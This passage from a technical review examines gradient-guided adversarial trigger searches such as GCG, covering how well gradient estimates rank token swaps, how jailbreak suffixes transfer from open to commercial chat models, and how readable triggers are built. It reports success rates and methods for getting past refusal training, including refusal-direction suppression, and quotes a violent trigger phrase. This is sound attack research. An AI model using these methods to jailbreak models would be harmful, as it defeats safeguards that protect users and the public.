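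The loss is also curved, even if everything before it in the model is linear. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the attacker's label a probability of one half, so the loss is 0.69, and a swap raises the score for that label by 4 units. The slope at the start is −0.5 per unit, so the estimated change is −2. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible for cross-entropy, and the true change is −0.68. This error by itself doesn't affect the search, which uses only the ranking of candidates, because a swap that raises the score more still lowers the loss more. Curvature inside the model is a bigger problem because it can reverse the order of two candidates, as it does with A and B.

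The effect of a swap also depends on swaps at other positions. Suppose two positions have one-number embeddings $x$ and $y$, both currently 0, and the loss is $(x+y-1)^2$. Changing either number to 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0. Changing both leaves it at 1, although the gradient estimates for the two swaps add up to a change of −4. The 2019 search computes gradients only once per round, so its shortlists don't account for these interactions, but its exact check does.

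### Direction and distance

The dot product that ranks the candidates is a product of three numbers:

$$d^\top g = \|d\|\,\|g\|\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the gradient. The length of $g$ is the same for every candidate at a position, so the ranking depends on the direction of the move and on its length. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that a distant token can therefore outrank a closer one that lies in a better direction.

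In the worked example, the loss falls fastest along the $x$ axis. If we add a fourth word, D, at $(2, 5)$, the move to D is 68 degrees off that direction, but it is so long that the estimated change in loss is −4, twice the decrease estimated for A. Swapping in D actually raises the loss from 1 to 26. Ranking by angle alone would put D last but still leave A and B tied.

Limiting the distance deals with both mistakes. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that a model handles abnormally, considers only tokens near the current one, where a Taylor estimate is most accurate. It argues that AutoPrompt and GCG instead compensate for inaccurate estimates by testing large batches of candidates. It also treats gradients with respect to embeddings as more accurate than gradients with respect to one-hot vectors, but the two give the same estimate, so the gain must come from staying close.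 As with Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule, the search can no longer reach distant words.

### Where the helpful swaps rank

If the estimate ranked swaps perfectly, Wallace and colleagues would have gained nothing in 2019 by testing more than one candidate per position.

Su and colleagues measured the error more directly. The systems they attacked turn each query and each passage into a vector and return the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. The attacker plants one 30-token passage, meant to be returned for as many queries as possible. Much like a universal trigger, this passage is one fixed text that lowers an average loss over many queries. They compared each swap's rank by gradient with its rank by true effect. The gradient's top guess was the best swap 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess would land in the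 top ten about once in 3,000 tries.

Cardoso and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result with ADAPT, their search for prompts that activate internal features of Gemma 2 2B. They took 50 features, half easy and half hard, and prompts saved from earlier GCG runs on each. For these prompts they generated 64 swaps from the 1,024 with the best estimates, and recorded which ones increased the feature's activation. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks. However, a disproportionate share of the total gain came from the top ranks, so the best estimates did occasionally identify an exceptionally good swap.

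The gradient was still informative about which part of the vocabulary to search, but much less informative about the order of the tokens within that part. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so all 1,024 candidates are in the top 0.4%, and the result concerns only the order within that group. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the ones with better estimates did yield more improvements.

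The two experiments also optimise different things. Su and colleagues use a loss averaged over many queries, which should smooth out the peculiarities of any one query. The other experiment optimises a feature's activation, which is not an attack loss. Some features respond to a single token, and Cardoso and colleagues compare finding it to looking for a needle in a haystack. The gradient at an unrelated token may give little indication of which token that is. An attack on a classifier or a chat model probably falls somewhere between these cases, so neither the 58% nor the almost even spread applies to it directly.

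### Gradient against random candidates

The fairest way to test the gradient is to replace only its shortlist of candidate tokens and keep the exact loss check. Su and colleagues drew candidates at random from the vocabulary, then, as in the gradient search, computed the true loss for each and made the best swap. On one dataset, the random version had to test 900 candidates per step to match the gradient version with 30.

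Even a noisy gradient ranking can greatly reduce the number of swaps a search has to test. As a simplified example, suppose that one in 1,000 random swaps lowers the loss, compared with three in 100 swaps on the gradient's shortlist. A search that tests 30 random swaps per step finds an improvement in 3% of its steps, while one that tests 30 swaps from the shortlist finds an improvement in 60%. Random search needs 900 tests per step to reach nearly the same rate.

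The advantage shrinks when both searches can test many candidates. The table shows the share of new queries for which the planted passage ranked in the top 20 of 10,000 passages. Each search tested 150 candidates at each of 2,000 steps, and the figures are averages over four runs on questions from Google users.

| Search system | Random candidates | Gradient, one position per step | Gradient, all positions |
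|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR, several datasets | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| DPR, one dataset | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

On Contriever, the attack succeeded on four out of five queries using only random candidates and the exact check. The gradient helped most on the two systems of medium difficulty, where it roughly doubled the success rate. On the DPR systems, every version had a low success rate with a single passage.

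A search can also choose candidates without the gradient, by drawing them from the tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. BEAST does this, extending a prompt one token at a time and keeping the versions with the best true scores. Cardoso and colleagues compared it with GCG on 486 features, and GCG reached a higher activation on 56.4% of them. GCG did better on features in the model's early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. This may be because the gradient for a late feature passes through more layers, each of which adds curvature. However, the two searches also build prompts differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect as cleanly as the one with random candidates.

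### Choosing the position

The last column of Su and colleagues' table comes from a different candidate rule, which tests the five tokens with the best estimates at each of the 30 positions. The one-position search also tests 150 candidates, but takes them all from one randomly chosen position. In 400 trials on Contriever, Su and colleagues pooled the candidates from both rules and from random sampling, then identified the best one. The list from all positions contained it more than 85% of the time, and the list from one position less than 13% of the time.

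This fits GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt, since GCG also draws its candidates from every position. But the result doesn't separate two possible explanations. The tokens ranked sixth to 150th at one position may be worse than the top five at other positions, or the chosen position may have been a bad one to change.

There is evidence that the position of a swap matters, and that the gradient contains information about it that GCG does not use. GCG ranks tokens within a position by the new token's slope, $h_w$, and chooses positions at random, so it never uses the current token's slope, $h_c$. Suppose the best replacement has a slope of −2 at each of two positions, and the current tokens have slopes of +3 and −1. The estimated changes, $h_w - h_c$, are −5 and −1, but GCG tries both positions equally often.

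Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, examined 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own slope was positive. The full estimate predicts this, so the term $h_c$ carries useful information. Li and colleagues also treat tokens with negative slopes as not worth replacing, but zero is not a natural cut-off, because a swap from a slope of −1 to one of −8 has a better estimate than a swap from +3 to −2.

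### Replacing the gradient with an approximation

If the exact check corrects the errors of the estimate, a somewhat inaccurate gradient should work almost as well as the exact one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this. Its method skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from one of the model's internal vectors, using a linear formula fitted to examples from the same model. The paper uses the predicted gradient in two kinds of attack on chat models.

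The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, for two attacks. One is GCG, and the other changes the embeddings directly in ten short steps along the gradient, without proposing candidate token swaps or checking their exact effect.

| Model | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Embedding steps, exact gradient | Embedding steps, predicted gradient |
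|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

Using predicted instead of exact gradients made no clear difference to GCG, since the gaps are well within the margins of error. It removed most of the embedding attack's success, probably because the errors build up from step to step, as Ciosek and colleagues suggest. The two attacks used different subsets of the requests, so exact and predicted gradients can only be compared fairly within each attack.

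The embedding attack also takes short steps, for which the first-order estimate is accurate, so a worse gradient can make it much less effective. A token swap moves much farther in embedding space, and its estimate has a large error even when the gradient is exact, so some extra error from the prediction makes little difference.

These results can't show how much GCG needs a gradient, because Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline tries only one random suffix per request and does no search. It succeeded on about 6% of the HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8% for Llama-2-7B. The counterpart of Su and colleagues' test would be to run GCG with random candidates and the exact check, and Ciosek and colleagues state that their baseline doesn't do this.

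### Errors the exact check cannot correct

The exact check removes bad swaps from the shortlist, but it can't recover good swaps that were left off it. Cardoso and colleagues found many of these. For the same saved prompts, they generated another 64 swaps from tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at each position, then looked up how the gradient would have ranked the ones that helped. Many ranked near the top, but another group ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient systematically undervalued. A shortlist would have to include almost the whole vocabulary to reach them. ADAPT instead takes half of its swaps from the model's own probabilities.

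The check also accepts whichever swap looks best at that step, which can lead the search into a dead end. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt on 50 features, chosen to favor hard ones. The runs differed only in their random choices of position and candidate. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the highest activation that any text in the reference dataset produced. Starting from a prompt written by the model gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

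## Do triggers found on one model work on others?

Triggers often keep some of their effect on models not used in the search, but the amount ranges from nearly all to none. Single words found on two entailment models ruined the accuracy of a third. A trigger that made one question-answering model give the attacker's answer to 48% of "who" questions did so for only 4% on another. The evidence for aligned models conflicts. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that their suffixes jailbroke several commercial chat models, while a 2024 study of 13 open models found inconsistent transfer.

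The attacker runs the search on a source model and wants to fool a target model. Transfer matters most when the target's weights are private.

### Different embeddings, same training data

In their entailment experiments, Wallace and colleagues tested triggers on the ELMo version of DA, which they had not used to find the triggers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the five best trigger words for each label.

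| Correct label | ESIM (source) | DA (source) | DA with ELMo (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The target lost as much accuracy as DA did on every label. The paper states that the ELMo model lost the most accuracy of the three models. This is true for entailment and contradiction examples, but on neutral examples ESIM lost 17 points more than the ELMo model.

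This is the most complete transfer in any of the 2019 experiments, and the least surprising, because all three models were trained on SNLI and could have learned the same dataset artefacts. The target's losses are also much closer to DA's than to ESIM's, which suggests that a shared architecture helps.

### Different architectures in question answering

The SQuAD triggers were found on BiDAF and tested on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two other versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also builds a word's embedding from its characters. The search used either one BiDAF model or two with different random starting weights. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered with exactly the attacker's phrase.

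| Question type | Source models | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | One or two | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | One | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who | Two | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When | One | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| When | Two | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where | One | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Where | Two | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

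For "why" questions, both searches returned the same trigger, and it worked better on the ELMo model than on BiDAF itself. The other triggers found on a single source model kept about a third of their success on average when transferred, and some kept almost none. Putting the bare answer "donald trump" in front of the passage had fooled BiDAF on 13.8% of "who" questions, so a full trigger that works on 4.2% of them on the ELMo model is of little use to an attacker.

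### Why a second source model helps

Searching on more than one model can improve transfer. Suppose the benefit of a token swap on model $m$ is $s + u_m$, where $s$ is the same for all models and $u_m$ is specific to model $m$. The search tests many swaps and keeps the one with the largest measured benefit, so it tends to pick swaps with a large $u_m$. That part of the benefit disappears on another model. Averaging over $K$ source models leaves $s$ unchanged, while the $u_m$ terms partly cancel out.

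If $s$ and every $u_m$ are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected benefit on the target is a fraction $K/(K+1)$ of the benefit measured on the sources. This is one half with one source and two thirds with two. Adding a second source also leaves less chance variation for the search to exploit, so the benefit on the sources falls by about 13%, while the benefit on the target rises by about 15%.

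The SQuAD results follow this pattern for the three question types where the two searches found different triggers. With a second source, average success fell from 46% to 39% on BiDAF and rose from 15% to 21% on the targets. Seven of the nine target figures rose, one by less than half a point, and two fell. Both sources were BiDAF models, so averaging could cancel effects specific to their starting weights but not effects specific to the architecture.

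Deleting tokens from a trigger gave further evidence that the search had overfitted it to the source model. Removing any token lowered success on BiDAF, but removing certain tokens raised it on the ELMo model. Shortening the "why" trigger from "why how ; known because : to kill american people ." to "why how because to kill american people ." raised its success on the ELMo model from 49.7% to 72.9%. Shorter triggers also raised success from 31.4% to 42.8% for "when" questions, from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions, and from 7.3% to 9.5% for "who" questions.

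These higher figures do not measure pure transfer, because Wallace and colleagues tested different deletions on the ELMo model and kept the version that worked best. To do the same, an attacker would need to send the target many questions and see its answers. Picking the best of many versions also inflates the result somewhat. The "why" trigger has seven tokens around the answer, which gives 128 ways to keep or delete them, and there were only 155 "why" questions. Chance could therefore add several points, but hardly all 23.

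### Larger models and other datasets

The racist trigger for the smallest GPT-2 worked almost as well on a larger version. Wallace and colleagues found that the smallest model wrote explicitly racist text 63% of the time and the 345-million-parameter model 58% of the time. With about 100 texts, the gap could easily be chance. The larger model's text was also more fluent. The two models learned from the same data and split text into the same tokens, so they differed little apart from size.

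Subhash and colleagues gave the same trigger to OPT-350M, a model of similar size from Meta, and report that it produced racist and offensive text, but they give no success rate. They observed that triggers transfer among models that use the same algorithm to split text into tokens. A shared algorithm may help because the target then receives the same token sequence that the search tested. It can't be necessary, though, because the SQuAD triggers had some effect on a model that takes characters as input, and the GCG suffixes worked on models with quite different vocabularies.

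Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) changed the architecture and the dataset separately in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. Their method produces readable phrases instead of gibberish. They attacked film-review classifiers built on BERT or an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. For the dataset test, they kept the LSTM and moved triggers between SST and IMDB, a collection of whole film reviews. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the target in percentage points.

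| Source and target | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to BERT | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT to LSTM | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| SST to IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| IMDB to SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

Changing the dataset weakened the attack about as much as changing the architecture did. Eight-word triggers from the same method lowered the accuracy of the LSTM they were made to attack by 62 points on positive reviews and 74 on negative ones. The transferred triggers probably lost more than half of their effect on average, though they may not all have had eight words. Triggers lost more effect when moved from SST to IMDB than from IMDB to SST, possibly because IMDB reviews are much longer, so the same phrase makes up a smaller part of the input.

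The trigger may account for little of the smallest loss, 13.9 points. In the 2022 experiments with triggers found on public language models, random words changed about 11% of a conventional RoBERTa classifier's correct predictions on SST, although that attacker had three tries per review. Both datasets contain film reviews, so these results also don't show whether a trigger would work on text about other subjects.

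### Commercial chat models in 2023

The GCG paper made a much stronger claim about transfer. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes by searching on both sizes of Vicuna, and a third by searching on those models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They attached the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to five commercial models. The table gives the attack success rates.

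| What the attacker added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
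| Any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Gibberish optimised on small open models clearly had an effect on larger closed ones. But the headline figures count a request as a success if any of four attempts worked. The scoring for PaLM-2 was even more lenient to the attack, since each attempt succeeded if any of eight replies complied. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for GPT-4, with 46.9% in this comparison and 53.6% elsewhere. On Claude 2, the attack worked on about eight of 388 requests.

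Using more source models had mixed results, as it had on SQuAD. Adding Guanaco raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Joining the suffixes greatly raised success on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

The search on four models overfit as well. Success on the commercial models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. Stopping early may therefore give an attacker a better suffix for the target, but the loss on the source models does not show when to stop.

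Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked better on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Their figures only weakly support this. The Vicuna suffix worked on PaLM-2, a Google model, nearly as often as on the two GPT models, although PaLM-2's eight replies make the comparison uneven. In another test, a suffix from LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies had the highest average success across the commercial models, but an average doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

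### The dispute over universality

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether this kind of transfer is dependable. They ran GCG on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three suffixes for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. They used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to identify harmful replies. They report how many percentage points each suffix added to the share of harmful replies, so that requests a model would have answered anyway don't count.

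Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat, and those optimised on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. But on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. These three had all gone through preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies, or scores for them, to train a model to favour better replies. For most of the easier targets, the only refusal training was fine-tuning on examples of good replies.

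Searching directly on the resistant models did not help much. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points, and two of them produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of search. Suffixes optimised on one size of Llama-2-Chat failed on the other, and suffixes optimised on other model families failed on both. The original GCG paper reported a much higher success rate of 84% on Llama-2-7B, but it used a different judge and a different set of requests.

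The clearest controlled comparison of the two kinds of training comes from Meade and colleagues, who fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the copy was almost as safe as the original, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across five collections, compared with none. But it did not learn the original's resistance to suffixes. A direct GCG attack succeeded against the copy within the first few steps, while the original held out much longer.

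The explanation is less clear across the 13 models. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted transferred suffixes, although its developers had not used preference optimisation for safety. Starling's developers started from OpenChat, so Starling may have inherited part of its resistance. The models also differ in their training data and original developers.

The test used the same 25 requests as the search, which favored the attacker, but it looked only at the first 64 tokens of each reply, which worked against the attacker. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because a company can add filters or patch a model without telling anyone.

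The paper's original title, which later versions changed, overstates its argument. The first version claims that most GCG runs fail to find a good suffix and that suffixes from any one set of source models fail on most other models. Even that version does not claim that no suffix transfers to models with preference training.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG suffixes can be universal even when the search uses one model and one request. Of 50 suffixes found on Llama-2, the best jailbroke it on 92% of the harmful requests. The set also included suffixes that worked on 86% of requests on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5.

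Both results can be true, because one is the best of 50 suffixes and the other is an average of three. Suppose that one suffix in 20 transfers well. A set of 50 would then have a 92% chance of containing at least one that does, but a set of three would have only a 14% chance, so the average of the three would usually be close to zero.

As with the fact-checking and flat-Earth triggers, the best figure matters more to an attacker, who can try all 50 suffixes on the target with a few requests if nobody notices or blocks the attempts. The average shows how a typical suffix behaves. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) agree with the sceptics on the typical case, reporting in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that attacks developed on open models do not consistently disrupt commercial ones.

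### What predicts transfer

If most suffixes fail to transfer but a few transfer widely, it is useful to ask what distinguishes those few. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG on four open chat models to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They studied transfer between requests and between models.

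The main tool is the refusal direction, a vector inside the model that earlier research had linked to refusing. It is the average of the model's internal vectors over harmful requests minus their average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes it comply with harmful ones.

Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the model's vector at the end of a request and $a'$ the vector at the end of the same request with a suffix. They measure three quantities:

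- the request's own alignment with refusal, $\langle a, v\rangle$;
- the suffix's push away from refusal, $\langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle$;
- the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moves the vector in all other directions.

For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the vector from $(5, 1)$ to $(2, 5)$, the alignment is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

All three quantities correlate strongly with transfer. Requests less aligned with the refusal direction are easier to jailbreak with a borrowed suffix, and suffixes with a stronger push work more widely. The orthogonal shift matters less, and its importance varies between models.

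Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicts whether a suffix made for one will work on the other. Among 990,000 combinations of suffix and new request per model, similarity raised the odds of success but explained at most 5% of the variation. Adding the identity of the request and the suffix brought the explained share to between 61% and 79%. Some requests are easy to attack with almost any suffix, and some suffixes work on nearly every request. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

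These are mostly correlations, but Ball and colleagues report higher success rates after changing the search according to them. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* similarly adds a term to the GCG loss that favors suffixes that switch off the model's refusal mechanism. Success on Llama-3 rose from 2% to over 56%, and the same suffixes reached 86% on GPT-3.5, 36% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o. Ordinary GCG raises the probability of one particular opening for the response, which may depend on quirks of the source model. A suffix that weakens refusal itself is more likely to work on other models if they represent refusal in a similar way.

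The choice of source model probably matters too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, which was the harder of the two models to jailbreak. This may mean that searching on a resistant model produces stronger suffixes, or only that Qwen is easier to jailbreak with any suffix.

*Snare* (2026) tested suffixes from three open models on the same set of targets, which had other architectures and included closed models. Suffixes from LLaMA-3-8B transferred best. But suffixes from models that resist attack don't always transfer well, since those from preference-trained models in the 2024 study of 13 models did not transfer consistently.

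*Snare* also tested transfer between a model and an adapted copy of it, which matters because many companies build products by adapting a public model. In three model families, suffixes that worked well on the base model failed every time on a copy with a small set of additional trained weights. But the researchers had trained those weights to defend against suffix searches, so the result does not show that ordinary adaptation would protect a product.

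## Can triggers read like ordinary language?

Researchers have made triggers that read much more naturally than "zoning tapping fiennes", but they are usually somewhat weaker. In the most direct comparison, a readable eight-word phrase cut a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 83% to 9%, while a gibberish trigger of the same length cut it to 3%. A phrase that makes sense can also change the correct answer.

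### Why the search produces gibberish

The loss in the 2019 search depends only on the target model's output, so a sentence and a string of unrelated words score the same if they have the same effect on that output. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) points out that fluent text makes up a small part of the space of possible prompts, and nothing keeps an unconstrained search within that part.

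Only a tiny fraction of token sequences read like ordinary language. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model is choosing between at each position. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 40 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The plausible share of all 20-token sequences is then about $(40/50{,}000)^{20}$, or one in $10^{62}$. A shortlist of 256 tokens picked without regard to the surrounding words would contain on average only 0.2 plausible ones, so even a search that starts from a normal sentence soon produces text that doesn't read like ordinary language.

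The search may also favour rare words, which often occur with just one label by chance. Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

### Searching among phrases

Song and colleagues limited the search to phrases that a text generator can write. The generator is part of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses a sentence into a vector and the decoder writes the sentence out again from that vector. A third network learns to turn random numbers into vectors like the encoder's. After training, a list of random numbers $n$ becomes a phrase $t$:

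$$t = \text{Decoder}(\text{Generator}(n))$$

The search changes $n$ instead of the words. Ordinary gradient steps work because $n$ is continuous, and the decoder turns each new $n$ into a phrase.

1. Draw a random list $n_0$ and decode it into a phrase.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of texts and compute the classifier's loss for the correct label, which this attack tries to raise.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $n$. Picking a word has no slope, so the decoder uses a trick with random noise, similar to GBDA's, that lets the gradient through.
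4. Move $n$ a step along the gradient. If it is now more than 10 units from $n_0$, pull it back to that distance.
5. Repeat for 1,000 steps, and run the whole search from 256 random lists.

The limit in step 4 keeps the phrases readable, because the decoder was trained to produce text only from lists that look like random draws. Lowering the limit leaves too few phrases for a strong attack, and raising it allows unnatural text.

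The attack scores each of the 256 results by adding the classifier's accuracy to 0.05 times the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, then picks the phrase with the lowest score. For example, a phrase that leaves accuracy at 10% and has a GPT-2 loss of 9 scores 0.55. The attack would instead pick a more fluent phrase that leaves accuracy at 15% and has a loss of 7, because it scores 0.50.

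The table shows the accuracy of a film-review classifier and of the entailment model ESIM. "2019 search" is a re-run of the original method on the same models with the same restricted vocabulary, which excluded sentiment words for the film reviews. The last column shows accuracy with the best of 256 phrases that the generator wrote at random, without using gradients.

| Examples | No trigger | 2019 search, 3 words | Readable, 3 words | 2019 search, 8 words | Readable, 8 words | Random phrases, 8 words |
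|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 18.9% | 43.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% | 43.2% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 9.1% | 20.0% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 39.7% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 47.2% | 54.6% | 23.0% | 26.8% | 42.8% |

The film-review results are the best evidence that a readable phrase can fool a classifier. "Combined energy efficiency" expresses no opinion of a film, yet when it was added to negative reviews, the classifier labeled only 20% of them correctly. Gradient guidance also clearly helped, since the eight-word phrases it found did much better than the best random ones.

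The entailment results are much weaker evidence. The three-word trigger was "he was jailed". A photo caption about dogs in a field doesn't support a hypothesis that begins with this claim, so "entailment" is arguably no longer the correct label. Almost any added statement would have the same effect, which would explain why random phrases worked as well as searched ones. Gibberish partly avoids this problem because it makes no claim.

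### How natural the phrases are

Song and colleagues measured naturalness automatically, using word frequency, GPT-2's loss and two online grammar checkers. On the first two measures, their triggers were closer to ordinary text than the 2019 triggers. Their entailment triggers even had a lower GPT-2 loss than the original hypotheses.

The grammar checkers showed a smaller difference. On film reviews, the first found errors in 12.5% of the words in the readable triggers and 15.6% of those in the 2019 triggers, and the second found 21.9% and 28.1%. These percentages probably come from only 32 words, because the paper lists a three-word, a five-word and an eight-word trigger for each of the two film-review labels. The first checker's figures would then be four and five errors. On the entailment task, the second checker found a larger gap, 8.3% against 20.8%, which would be four and ten errors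 in 48 words.

Online workers compared pairs of triggers and preferred the readable one 78% of the time and the 2019 one 11%. When the triggers were followed by real text, they preferred the readable one 61% to 22%. In a second test, workers judged whether a single text was natural.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| With a readable trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
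| With a 2019 trigger | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |

The workers still judged half of the texts with readable triggers to be unnatural, more than three times the rate for ordinary text. Some of the phrases are ungrammatical, such as "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". The workers earned one cent per judgement, so they had little reason to read closely, and a careful reader might notice more.

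### Keeping a claim's meaning

A readable trigger can still make the attacked claim false. The ordinary search against the fact checker often found negations, so Atanasova and colleagues built their model of sentence similarity into the search itself. If $g$ is the gradient of the fact checker's loss, $g'$ the gradient of the similarity model's loss, and $e$ and $o$ the embeddings in the two models, the search ranks each replacement $w$ for the current word $c$ by

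$$0.6\,(e_w - e_c)^\top g + 0.4\,(o_w - o_c)^\top g'$$

With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token, because leaving a claim alone is the surest way to preserve its meaning.

The second objective weakened every attack, most of all the one that turns "supported" into "refuted". The ten best triggers lowered the fact checker's F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to only 0.702 on average, while those from the ordinary search lowered it to 0.060. A large part of the drop to 0.702 came from one word, "never", which cut F1 to 0.048. The other nine triggers averaged about 0.775. "Never" is a negation and scored about as low on similarity as "nobody", so the second objective did not reliably exclude words that reverse a claim. The search also took about six times as long as the ordinary one.

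A single trigger word in front of a claim still looks odd, even if the claim keeps its meaning. Perplexity rises only slightly, from an average of 11.9 for claims without a trigger to 13.0 with one, probably because one word has little influence on the average for a whole sentence.

Atanasova and colleagues therefore had GPT-2 write new claims around the triggers. They trained it further on fact-checking data, where each example contained a claim, a piece of evidence and a list of five words. One word came from the claim and the other four were random, so the model learned to use whichever word fit. To attack the fact checker, they replaced the five words with triggers. Given evidence about the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry and a list of triggers that included "already", GPT-2 wrote "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize". A separate entailment model then removed claims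 that did not appear to have the intended label.

Two people rated the quality of 312 such claims from 1 to 5 and decided on their true labels.

| Claims | Fact checker's F1 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 0.866 | |
| Written around ordinary triggers | 0.534 | 4.33 |
| Written around meaning-preserving triggers | 0.635 | 4.63 |

The claims are coherent, but it's unclear how much of the drop in F1 comes from the triggers. The paper gives no result for claims that GPT-2 wrote without trigger words, and a fact checker may do worse on any machine-written claim. The two raters also often disagreed about the true label, with an agreement of 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disputed cases. The attack is also less universal, because the attacker needs a new sentence for each piece of evidence.

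### A penalty for improbable text

Later methods put fluency directly into the loss. If $L(a)$ is the average attack loss for a trigger $a$ of $n$ tokens, the search minimises

$$L(a) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The probabilities come from a language model, which may be the target itself. The second term is the average cross-entropy of the trigger's tokens, which is the logarithm of the trigger's perplexity, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Suppose a gibberish trigger has an attack loss of 0.5 and an average cross-entropy of 9, and a readable one has 1.0 and 5. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the totals are 0.95 and 1.25, so the gibberish trigger has the lower loss. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.3 and 2.0, which favors the readable trigger.

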